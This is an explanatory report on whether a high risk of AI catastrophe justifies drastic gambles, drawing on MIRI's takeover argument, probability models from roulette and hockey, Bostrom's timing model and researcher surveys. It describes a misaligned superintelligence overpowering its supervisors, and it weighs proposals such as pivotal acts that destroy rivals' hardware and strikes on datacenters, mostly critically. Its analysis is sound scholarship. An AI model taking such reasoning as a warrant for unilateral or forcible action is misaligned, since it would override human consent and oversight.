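# Whether a High Baseline Risk of AI Catastrophe Justifies High-Variance Gambles

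## The argument in five premises

Some people who study advanced AI believe that it will probably end in catastrophe if current trends continue. Some of them conclude that careful, ordinary measures are so likely to fail that drastic and risky ones are the better bet, much as a losing team abandons its defence in the last minutes. Their critics, some of whom share the forecast, think this conclusion is wrong and dangerous.

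In a simple example, a cautious course gives humanity a 10% chance of surviving the arrival of advanced AI, while backers of a drastic alternative say their plan would give it a 20% chance. The drastic plan is twice as good if both figures are right, survival is all that counts, and there is no third course. The dispute is over whether these conditions hold.

### Why some people expect catastrophe by default

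The worry is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the subject for two decades, published a compact version of the pessimistic case, *The Problem*, in 2025.

The argument starts from the claim that nobody knows how to solve alignment, the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. Developers train a large neural network until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing goals into it. This doesn't settle what the system will do in situations unlike its training, above all one in which it could overpower the people supervising it. Because more resources and less interference help with almost any goal, MIRI expects a superintelligence with the wrong goals to push humanity aside while pursuing them.

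Several companies and countries are also developing AI at once, so if one project stops out of caution, the others can continue without it. People usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and then fixing the fault, but that is impossible if the failure kills everyone who could have fixed it. Pessimists call this the problem of the "first critical try". Developers can test weaker systems beforehand, but the lessons have to carry over to a system strong enough to defeat humanity.

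Other safety researchers dispute this. In the online discussion of *The Problem*, one critic argued that a change of setting does not by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and that pessimists have to show what is special about this change. A commenter also estimated that an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if the world gets three years with roughly human-level systems before superintelligence arrives.

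Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, also fears catastrophe, but for a different reason. Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies, whether or not the AI itself slips out of control. If Nielsen is right, a gamble that produces an obedient superintelligence would not by itself remove the danger.

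### Baseline risk, variance and the floor

In what follows, *catastrophe* means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the standard definition of an existential risk, which is similar but covers all intelligent life originating on Earth.

*Baseline risk* is the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the gamble in question and everything else goes on as expected. The second condition is easy to overlook. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%", but only if governments mount no aggressive policy response in the near term. Suppose someone accepts 95% on that condition, gives such a response a one-in-five chance, and thinks it would cut the risk to 50%. Their baseline risk is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%. The chance of survival without the gamble is then 14% rather than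 5%, so a gamble with a 10% chance of survival, which would have doubled the 5%, is worse than caution.

*Variance* measures how widely the possible results of a choice spread around their average. A *high-variance gamble* is a strategy whose possible results spread more widely, for better and for worse, than those of the cautious course. People who favour such gambles need not enjoy risk. Expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, scores an option by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. As *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) explains, variance does not affect this score, because a result with half the probability and twice the value contributes the same amount. Someone who reasons this way values a wide spread only if it brings a better chance of survival.

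Variance does not identify gambles very well either. If the only outcomes are survival (worth 1) and catastrophe (worth 0), the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. That gives 0.09 for the cautious course and 0.16 for the drastic plan, but a routine programme of safety research that raised survival to 20% would also score 0.16. The research programme and the drastic plan differ in which worlds they save. Among a hundred worlds like this one, caution saves ten. The research programme saves those ten and ten more. The drastic plan also saves twenty, but it might do so by wrecking eight of the original ten and rescuing eighteen of the other ninety. The gamble therefore risks the worlds that caution would have saved, and the higher the baseline risk, the fewer of those there are.

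The *floor* is the worst possible outcome. Many people dislike variance because a wide spread of outcomes includes bad ones, but this reason is much weaker for someone already close to the floor.

### The premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. If events take their present course, the result will very probably be catastrophe.
2. Nothing much worse than that catastrophe can happen.
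3. The gamble offers a better chance of avoiding catastrophe than the cautious course does.
4. No better option exists, and waiting to learn more is not a better option either.
5. Whoever takes the gamble is entitled to take it.

Therefore, someone should take the gamble.

The 10% in the opening example comes from the first premise, and its exact size matters because it limits how much a gamble can lose. At a baseline risk of 90%, a gamble can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 10 percentage points, while at 50% it can lower it by up to 50. "How certain the default catastrophe is" covers the evidence for high estimates and how much to trust them.

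Premise 2 lets a gambler ignore how the plan might fail in the other 80% of cases, because under that premise every failure ends in the same place. If some failures are worse than the default, comparing the two percentages is no longer enough to decide whether to gamble, because the gamble's percentage doesn't reflect that added harm. "Outcomes worse than the default, and successes that do not last" covers this problem, as well as gambles that work for a while and then fail, which are also a problem for premise 3.

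The 20% in premise 3 comes from the plan's backers. If there is an even chance that they have misjudged the plan and it cannot work at all, the true figure is 10%, and the plan has no advantage over caution. "When taking more risk raises the chance of success" covers the conditions under which a wider spread of outcomes helps, and "Pivotal acts" applies premise 3 to one family of plans.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook when someone describes the choice as one between two courses. A third course that offered 25% would defeat the gamble even if premises 1 to 3 were all true. Waiting is also a third course. If the gamble will still be available next year, delaying it loses little, and the forecast may change in the meantime, whereas a gamble that has gone wrong cannot be undone. The value of keeping a choice open is called *option value*, and a defender of the gamble has to show that the opportunity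 will expire before more knowledge arrives. Much of the dispute in "Racing to build it first" is about whether it will, and the question comes up again with pivotal acts.

The last premise is about whether an actor may take the gamble, while the first four are about what would happen. Someone could accept those four and still deny that one company or one government may stake everybody's survival on its own estimate. A defender will reply that an actor can do without others' consent when the alternative is near-certain death. That reply assumes the estimate is sound, but acting without the others removes one of the main checks on it. This premise is tested in the sections "Acting without others' agreement" and "Preventive force by states".

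### Effort, costly caution and gambling

People often move from "the risk is very high" to "so we should gamble" without noticing that two weaker conclusions lie in between.

The weakest is that high risk justifies effort, meaning that people should work on the problem, fund it and talk about it. Even this does not follow from the size of the risk alone. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, an essay from April 2026, discusses the complaint that AI safety work is a "Pascal's mugging", a demand that people act on a minuscule chance of an enormous payoff. The essay argues that a high probability of doom does not answer the complaint, because what matters is the probability that a particular person's effort averts it. It considers that probability high enough, since most readers are only about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. Whether or not that estimate is right,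 the same reasoning applies to gambles, because the probability of a catastrophe does not show how likely a gamble is to prevent it.

A stronger conclusion is that high risk justifies caution even if society must accept large and fairly predictable losses (slower science, forgone profits, intrusive monitoring of computer hardware) to reduce the risk. MIRI holds this view. Its remedy for a risk above 90% is a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence until researchers can show that it is safe, and it rejects the idea that the "right" people need only build it before the wrong ones do. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over its own research. A halt would cause large losses, but it would not obviously gamble with the remaining chance of survival.

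This report is about the third conclusion, that high risk justifies gambling. It needs premises 2 to 5 as well as premise 1, and arguments for effort or caution do not supply those four.

Caution and gambling are not always easy to separate. A worldwide ban is meant to be cautious, but enforcing it may be a gamble. A research programme can also become a gamble if it speeds up the dangerous technology, which is Nielsen's complaint about much alignment work.

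### Four uses, and a disagreement among pessimists

People have used the argument, or something close to it, to defend four kinds of strategy. One is the *pivotal act*, an action that decisively raises the chance of a good long-term future, such as destroying the specialised chips of every rival project. Such acts are usually imagined as done with advanced AI. Another is *unilateral action*, in which one party takes a step that affects everyone without the others' agreement. A third is preventive force by states. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for governments to be ready to strike a "rogue datacenter". The last is racing, on the ground that someone will build dangerous AI anyway, so the more careful party should build it first.

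Models of racing mostly explain behaviour rather than justify it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a "preemption" world in which two states race, although both accept that the race will probably end in ruin, because each fears the other's head start more than ruin. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and therefore cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so making it larger deters nobody. Both results are reasons to expect gambling under high risk, but not to think it wise.

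People who agree that the risk is high can still disagree about gambling. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, examined the case for forcible pivotal acts, which at least a dozen people he had met seriously supported. They reasoned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, could cause extinction, and that even if the first group to build it made it safe, some other project would eventually build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch accepted both claims about the danger, with a small amendment to the second, but rejected the conclusion. He argued that a group with AI that powerful does not have to act alone, because it can show what its systems do to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and they can help bring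 in regulation.

Critch denies premise 4. Some of his readers thought he had misdescribed the disagreement. One replied that the people he criticised had committed no fallacy but were "much more pessimistic" about gathering the evidence and persuading global institutions, and added that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". Another suspected that many supporters of pivotal acts would give the strategy a low chance of success and regulation a lower one. If so, the two camps disagree more about governments than about AI.

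Yudkowsky's estimates are among the gloomiest, but he regards most wild schemes as unlikely to work and likely to do harm. This makes him a harder case for anyone who thinks that despair leads to recklessness. The essay *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* proposes a more hopeful attitude than his, borrowed from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly stops trying to limit the damage and plays for the few draws, or "outs", that could still win. The essay adds that this does not justify crazy or violent plans, most of which it considers bad plans anyway. Several readers objected that a card player knows which cards remain in the deck. They argued that someone who plays to the outs they can think of may destroy others they never noticed, without realising they had assumed there were none.

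One of them added that it is much easier to devise a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan that inspires many good plans and a few reckless ones could still do net harm. The essay's author conceded the worry but thought that people drawn to destructive schemes tend to be bad at carrying them out. The example given was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. The attack fell far short of the cult's ambitions but still killed more than a dozen people.

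## When taking more risk raises the chance of success

Premise 3, the claim that a gamble offers a better chance of avoiding catastrophe than caution does, rests on a sound idea. Someone who will probably fail can often improve their chances by making the result less predictable, even if the average result gets worse. Mathematicians and sports analysts have worked out in some detail when this is true.

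### The threshold model

Suppose a project will end in some measurable result, such as points scored or money in the bank, and only reaching a certain mark counts. A narrow miss is as bad as a wide one, and there is no prize for clearing the mark by a long way. This is a *threshold payoff*. Suppose also that the result follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m and spread s, where s is the standard deviation, so that about two-thirds of possible results lie within s of the mean. If the mark is T, the chance of success is

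Φ((m − T) / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. The fraction in the brackets is the distance between the expected result and the mark, counted in spreads. At zero the chance of success is 50%.

More spread raises the chance of success if and only if m is below T. A larger s brings the fraction closer to zero, which raises the chance when the fraction is negative (m below T) and lowers it when the fraction is positive (m above T). In both cases the chance moves towards 50% but never crosses it, so more spread alone cannot turn a probable failure into a probable success.

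If a team's expected result is two units below the mark needed for success, doubling the spread of possible results from 1 to 2 raises its chance of success from 2.3% to 15.9%. For a team whose expected result is one unit above the mark, the same change lowers the chance from 84% to 69%.

Extra spread usually lowers the mean. If doubling the spread lowers the mean by half a unit, the gamble raises the chance of success only for a team that starts more than half a unit short, with a chance of failure above about 69%. That threshold rises to 84% if the mean falls by one unit and 98% if it falls by two. A 90% baseline risk would therefore justify the gamble in the first two cases but not the third. Judging whether a baseline risk justifies a gamble requires some idea of how much the gamble lowers the mean.

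Doubling the spread without lowering the average outcome helps most when a team has a 91% chance of failure, where it adds about 16 percentage points to the chance of success. Beyond that point, the gain shrinks as the odds get worse. For a team expected to fall four units short, the chance of success rises from 0.003% to 2.3%. That is a very large improvement as a ratio or in log odds, which some pessimists use to measure progress, but it is a gain of just over two percentage points.

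Basketball analysts give the same advice. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) recommends the safer two-point shot to a team that will probably win and the riskier three-point shot to one that will probably lose. *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog* (2011) defines risk as the variance of a team's final score, and concludes that the weaker team should accept more of it even if that lowers its expected score. An underdog wins only when it plays well and its opponent plays badly, and more variable scores make this more likely.

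Widening a bell curve always adds very good outcomes along with very bad ones, because the curve is symmetrical. A real plan, however, can add many new ways of losing badly and no new way of winning, so that its variance rises while its chance of success stays the same or falls. Anyone defending a gamble therefore has to show that some of the extra spread lies above the threshold for success.

### Bold play

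Casino games illustrate this without a bell curve. A gambler has $20 and needs $40 tonight. Shepp (2009) motivates the problem with a debt to the mafia, who will kill anyone who doesn't repay in full, so any amount short of the target is worthless. The only game available is roulette. According to Berkeley City College, 18 of the 38 sections on an American wheel are red, and a bet on red pays even money.

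The gambler could stake all $20 on one spin, or make smaller bets until the money doubles or runs out. If each bet is $20/n, the chance of reaching $40 is 1 / (1 + (10/9)^n), where 10/9 is the ratio of losing sections to winning ones.

| Stake per spin | Chance of reaching $40 |
|---|---|
| $20 | 47.4% |
| $10 | 44.8% |
| $5 | 39.6% |
| $2 | 25.9% |
| $1 | 10.8% |

A gambler trying to double $20 on even-money roulette bets is more than four times as likely to succeed by staking it all at once as by betting a dollar at a time. The house keeps, on average, a little over five cents of every dollar staked, so a single $20 bet loses an average of $1.05. Betting a dollar at a time takes about 298 spins on average to either double the money or lose it all, and the average loss is $15.66.

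Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved the general result in a 1965 book. In a game that favours the house, a gambler who must reach a target can do no better than *bold play*, which means staking everything at each turn, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Shepp notes that other strategies can sometimes do equally well.

Random Services' *Red and Black*, a web text based on that book, explains that no pattern of betting can raise the gambler's expected fortune when each bet loses on average. Bold play is the right choice for someone who has to play, but a gambler without a debt would do better to keep the $20.

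The advice reverses when the odds favor the player. Suppose 20 of the 38 sections win. One $20 bet now succeeds 52.6% of the time, while repeated $1 bets succeed 89.2% of the time, because a small advantage adds up over many bets. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks steady work on AI safety is slowly gaining ground should prefer many small steps.

### Pulling the goalie

In ice hockey, a team that is losing near the end may swap its goalkeeper for an extra attacker, leaving its net empty. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) used scoring rates from the 2015–16 National Hockey League season to work out when a team should do this, as an exercise in risk for investors. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Pulling the goalkeeper raises a team's own chance to 1.97% and its opponent's to 4.30%.

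Pulling the goalkeeper greatly worsens a team's expected goal difference, but with ten seconds left and one goal to make up, it triples the chance of drawing level. The opponent's 4.30% chance of scoring does no harm at that point, because losing by two is no worse than losing by one. Earlier in the game, an opponent's goal hurts the team, which might otherwise have recovered. Asness and Brown started from the last ten seconds, where the right choice is plain, and worked backwards in ten-second steps. At each step they compared the league points a team could expect from pulling the goalkeeper and from waiting.

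"Pulling the Goalie" (Asness and Brown) concludes that a hockey team one goal down should pull its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, though coaches usually wait until the last minute or so. A team two goals down should do it with 13 minutes left. Compared with never pulling the goalkeeper, the best timing gains a team about 0.05 league points a game, or roughly four over a season, enough to change which teams reach the playoffs.

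The example fits the threshold model closely. Pulling the goalkeeper lowers the expected goal difference, but it raises the combined scoring rate from 1.30% to 6.27% per ten seconds, which a little more than doubles the spread of the goal difference. Asness and Brown compare the team to the owner of a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price before a set date. If the share is far below that price and the date is close, the owner wants the share price to swing as much as possible. They call pulling the goalkeeper an insurance move because it reduces the risk of losing.

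They also offer an explanation for why coaches wait so long. A coach who pulls the goalkeeper early and loses heavily looks foolish, while one who loses narrowly by the usual method keeps his reputation. Observers blame people more for a bold action that fails than for continuing with an ordinary one that was already failing. Fear of blame can therefore make even experts who badly want to win reluctant to gamble, and a defender of drastic action on AI could fairly suspect the same of politicians and laboratory heads.

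The reply to that defender is that Asness and Brown based their calculation on 126,425 minutes of even-strength play and 2,206 minutes with a goalkeeper pulled. They could also check how much an error would change the result. If the extra attacker were 25% less effective than they measured, coaches should still pull the goalkeeper with about four minutes left, and the effect would have to be 60% smaller to justify waiting until the last minute. An earlier draft used badly wrong scoring rates, but correcting them after a statistician caught the error moved the answer by only thirty seconds.

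Other analysts, using different data and assumptions, have put the best time to pull the goalie from about a minute and a half to eight minutes before the end. *A Modification to Pull the Goalie*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, takes account of where the puck is and finds the six-minute result consistent with its lead author's 2001 work. Well-informed people can therefore agree that coaches wait too long but still disagree considerably about the best time.

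In Asness and Brown's model, a team four goals down should pull its goalkeeper at any time, even early in the first period, which would raise its expected points from 0.09 to 0.14. But they concede that their simplifications are probably least reliable in such hopeless cases. The AI argument concerns a similar case, a side that is losing by a lot with an unknown amount of time to play.

### The company with five thousand dollars

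Start-up founders use a similar rule. A company is "default-dead" if, on its present course, it will run out of money before it breaks even, and the conventional advice is that such a company should take high-variance bets. A "default-alive" company should not stake much of its value on one bet, even a favourable one.

The usual example is Federal Express. In the early 1970s the company had $5,000 left and a $24,000 fuel bill due on Monday. Its founder, Fred Smith, had just failed to raise money from the defence contractor General Dynamics, so he flew to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack.

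The story is plausible, but nearly all of it comes from Smith. Priceonomics traces it to a memoir by Roger Frock, then FedEx's head of operations, who recalled finding about $32,000 in the account on Monday and asking Smith where it had come from. Frock could vouch for the balance and for what Smith told him, but he was not at the blackjack table, and no journalist checked the story at the time. Smith repeated it for decades, including in a television interview and, according to Fox Business' *How Fred Smith rescued FedEx from bankruptcy by playing blackjack*, in a 2017 *Forbes* essay. Later versions add little independent support. Now I Know's *How FedEx Gambled Its Way to Success* quotes Frock's memoir, and Hou's *Gambling for redemption or ripoff* (2022) opens a discussion of risk-taking by firms with the same sums and dialogue.

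Smith played down the effect. "The $27,000 wasn't decisive," he said in Entrepreneur's *Fred Smith An Overnight Success*, which says he made the trip on impulse while waiting for a flight home. The winnings paid for one week. Priceonomics credits the company's survival over the following months to loans and to employees who agreed to delay cashing their pay cheques, until it secured $24.5 million in new funding and a $27.5 million loan. The gamble gave the company time to use these ordinary remedies, which would not have helped if it had no customers.

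Smith's reasoning was sound, though, on the facts he gave. When Frock asked how he could take their last $5,000, Smith replied, "What difference did it make?" Without fuel the planes could not fly, so $5,000 was worth little more than nothing to the company. His chances were still poor. If a game doesn't favour the player, the expected final sum cannot exceed the starting sum, so the chance of turning $5,000 into $24,000 is at most 5/24, or about 21%. About four in five founders who tried this would have lost, and people retell those stories less often than the successes.

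### Survival as the only thing that counts

In all these examples, a wide spread is useful in a quantity that affects the final result, such as goals scored or dollars. The final result has only two possible values. The team either avoids defeat or loses, and the debtor either lives or dies. If a choice about AI can lead only to survival or catastrophe, all that matters is which option has the higher chance of survival.

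Let caution give a chance p of survival and the gamble a chance q. If survival has value S and catastrophe has value C, the expected value of the gamble minus that of caution is (q − p)(S − C). Since S is larger than C, the gamble is better exactly when q is larger than p, no matter how much better survival is than catastrophe.

The variance of the final outcome doesn't distinguish a drastic plan from a safe research programme, or a likely loser from a likely winner. A gambler making dollar bets fails 89% of the time on the ordinary wheel and succeeds 89% of the time on the wheel with 20 winning sections, yet the standard deviation of the final sum is about $12.40 in both cases.

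A person's attitude to risk makes no difference here either. The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* is the best-known theory on which rational people may give extra weight to bad outcomes. If an option has two possible outcomes, its value under this theory is the value of the worse outcome plus r(p) times the improvement from worse to better, where p is the chance of the better outcome and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might have r(p) = p². That person counts a 10% chance of survival as 1% and a 20% chance as 4%, so they still choose the 20% chance. Any r that rises with p gives the same ranking.

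People who accept the two-outcome picture therefore can't reject a gamble for being reckless or defend it for being brave. Any disagreement between them is about whether q is larger than p.

Attitudes to risk matter again when there are three possible outcomes. Suppose that caution gives a 20% chance of a modest future, worth 50, and the gamble gives a 12% chance of a splendid one, worth 100, with catastrophe, worth 0, otherwise. On average the gamble scores 12 and caution scores 10. With the risk-averse weighting r(p) = p², the gamble scores 1.44 and caution scores 2. Two people who agree on every probability and value, including a baseline risk of 80%, can therefore make opposite choices. Attitudes to risk matter in this way for anyone who would accept a lower chance of survival for a much better future, a trade people can easily overlook when they say "we are probably doomed anyway".

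### What the examples have that AI strategy may lack

Applying the threshold model to AI requires defining what m and T measure. One candidate is how reliably developers can control a system when it becomes able to overpower them. If MIRI is right that there will be only one critical try, a near miss is as bad as a wide one, so the payoff depends only on whether the threshold is reached. But if a partly aligned system could leave people with a damaged but tolerable future, near misses have some value, and more spread puts that value at risk.

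Roulette players also know their odds, and hockey analysts can estimate theirs from past games, but nobody has a record of previous attempts to survive superintelligence. Asness and Brown describe the same problem in investing, where people have to learn from a single history, while coaches see the same situation thousands of times.

In the threshold model, suppose someone is unsure whether humanity is two units short of the mark or one unit ahead. Doubling the spread adds 13.6 percentage points to the chance of success in the bad case and subtracts 15 in the good one, so it raises the overall chance only if the person is more than about 52% sure of the bad case. If doubling the spread also lowers the mean by half a unit, the gain shrinks to 8.3 points and the loss grows to 24.3, and the person needs to be about 75% sure. The person may also be wrong about the gamble itself, since people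 who choose the most promising of many schemes usually choose one they have overrated (the *optimiser's curse*).

Casino rules stay the same while the gambler plays, but even small changes in them can alter the best strategy. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, studied a casino that caps each bet. For a gambler trying to reach $100, bold play is still the best strategy with a $25 cap but may not be with a $30 cap. A drastic move in AI would change the game far more than a betting limit does, since rivals might speed up, and governments might seize the project or retaliate. In the model, these reactions lower m or raise T, and the planner has to estimate their effect before making the move.

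Some changes in the rules favour haste, however. Chen et al., in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, consider a debt that grows while the gambler plays, and cite a proof that bold play is still optimal in red-and-black. If competition makes safety harder to achieve each year, there is a similar reason to act early. But people who act early still have to know roughly how much time is left. A trailing hockey team should keep its goalkeeper on the ice with 6 minutes 20 seconds left and take him off ten seconds later, and everyone in the arena can see the time. The coach can also send him back if the team draws level, whereas an attack on someone's computing centres can't be undone.

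In these games, losing badly is no worse, or barely worse, than losing narrowly. Asness and Brown point out a small exception in hockey, where goal difference can settle a tie in the final standings. For Smith, the worst outcome was bankruptcy. In an interview in the Academy of Achievement's *Frederick W. Smith*, he compared that with his service in Vietnam, saying that what his company stood to lose was money and that "losing wasn't the worst thing in the world". Managers of failing firms sometimes gamble because creditors will bear the extra losses, which economists call gambling for resurrection. In such cases, the limit on losses protects only the manager.

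The debtor at the roulette table risks his own $20 and his own life. Smith had put much of his wealth into Federal Express, but the $5,000 he gambled belonged to the company, and his investors and employees had no say in the trip. With AI, several parties might each gamble with everyone's survival. If three developers each take a gamble with the same odds as one bet on red, the results are independent, and any single failure kills everyone, the chance that everyone survives is 47.4% cubed, or 10.6%. That is slightly lower than the chance of success for the gambler who bets a dollar at a time.

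## How certain the default catastrophe is

A gamble is worth taking only if catastrophe is likely enough without it, so it matters a good deal whether that risk is 10%, 50% or 95%. Well-informed people give all three figures, partly because they are answering different questions.

### What a baseline includes

Few published estimates give the kind of baseline this argument needs. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a claim that is conditional on someone building superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes them as regarding its arrival as "an almost certain doom". But they also want nations to enforce a global ban on building it, so the book's near-certainty, like MIRI's 90%, overstates the baseline for anyone who gives a ban a real chance.

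*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University took a question from a survey of AI researchers and inserted a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded". That word can add a condition to the question, so someone who expects governments to step in should give a higher number with the parenthesis than without it.

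The baseline also has to include what the person considering the gamble would otherwise do. If the head of an AI company compares a drastic plan with doing nothing, the comparison leaves out what the company's safety staff could achieve under an ordinary plan.

The level of risk also depends on the period it covers. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk of human extinction from AI above 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A 10% risk in every decade would add up to about 54% by 2100, but the total might stay close to 10% if nearly all the risk falls in the few years when superintelligence arrives. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, covers survival over a few thousand years.

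### Humanity's prospects and one person's

An online discussion of the start-up rule about "default-dead" companies asked whether humanity, without transformative AI, is default-alive or default-dead. One participant put humanity's chance of surviving many millennia at 90%. Another suspected that humanity is default-alive but that individual people, who make the decisions, are default-dead, since each will die within a few decades. A third expected most people to accept large risks for a chance at immortality, because most don't give great weight to the far future, as longtermists do.

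Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, noting that about 170,000 people die every day. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a well-behaved superintelligence brought medicine that held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If launching it had a chance x of killing everyone at once, their expected remaining life would be (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 whenever x is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the 40, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to 33%.

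Someone who counts only humanity's survival gets a very different limit on acceptable risk. If humanity has a 90% chance of lasting for millennia without superintelligence, a launch with more than a 10% risk of extinction lowers that chance, even if success would remove every other danger. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) found a similar gap, in which a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, while selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk.

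So Bostrom's calculation doesn't support premise 1, because ordinary death from old age, however bad, is not a catastrophe in the sense used here. Someone who gambles to escape it is making a different argument, in which the baseline is nearly 100% because everybody dies. The two arguments are easy to confuse, particularly for a decision-maker in his sixties.

Nor does a high risk always favour haste in Bostrom's own model. He lets the risk of a launch shrink as safety research advances, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. The best time to wait is then

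t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which it shrinks, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the risk starts at 90% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about 15 years, by which time the risk is 19%. If it halves every year, the wait is under 5 years. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once with a risk of 90%, because waiting buys almost nothing. The rate of progress on safety therefore decides as much as the initial risk does, and people who quote only the initial risk leave it out.

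Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's whole analysis. He criticizes it for counting only people now alive, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish concern for future generations. He also thinks people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life, let alone 20% or 95%. And he is shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent, since he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree first.

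Bostrom concedes part of this. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that he had left out the analysis from the standpoint of minimising existential risk, and the paper disclaims support for any particular policy. He suggested in reply to readers that concern for existing people might be one component of a fuller moral view. He also pointed out to critics that voters and governments usually care about even fewer people than the paper counts, since they give little weight to foreigners.

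The point about preferences seems the most damaging. A purely selfish person who refuses a 10% risk must regard 1,400 healthy years as at most about 11% better than 40, which is an odd belief. Most people who would refuse probably also care whether their children live and whether the world goes on, so for them the relevant baseline is humanity's.

### What people currently estimate

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The main question was how probable it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This outcome is close to catastrophe as defined here. The question has no time limit and is not conditional on any policy.

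The table compares the answers with those of two other groups. Its 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the survey.

| Who answered | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
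| 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience of the Harvard event, before it began | The researchers' question with "unimpeded" added | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The researchers are the broadest sample. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and 26% gave at least 25%. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts warns that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

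The reliability of these answers is disputed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that asking about extinction in the way the 2023 round did inflates the risk people report. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that four variations of the question got similar answers, with medians of 5% in three cases and 10% in one, and that 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. That shows the result does not depend on one phrasing or on pessimists being more likely to finish. It can't show what people would have said if nobody had raised an outcome like extinction. Wording does matter elsewhere in the survey. Researchers' median estimate of when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but when the question was about automating every occupation, it was 2098.

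The summit attendees lead or advise organisations that work on such risks, so they are more likely than most people to think the risks are large. They also disagreed about what they were estimating. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but added that disempowerment would not necessarily make the future bad. A person can therefore give a high estimate without expecting a catastrophe in the sense used here.

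Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky above 95%, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio at 20%, and Yann LeCun, who shared that award, below 0.01%. It adds that people define "doom" differently. In 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former staff of the big AI companies. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a figure he considers absurdly high. Palisade says the sample isn't representative, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes. It found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

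Forecasting contests tend to produce lower figures. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together subject experts and people with excellent forecasting records. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Those forecasts predate ChatGPT, and some participants would surely answer differently now.

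Polls that don't ask for probabilities are of little use for this purpose. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% called it very plausible, but respondents may have meant different probabilities by that phrase, some perhaps as low as 10%.

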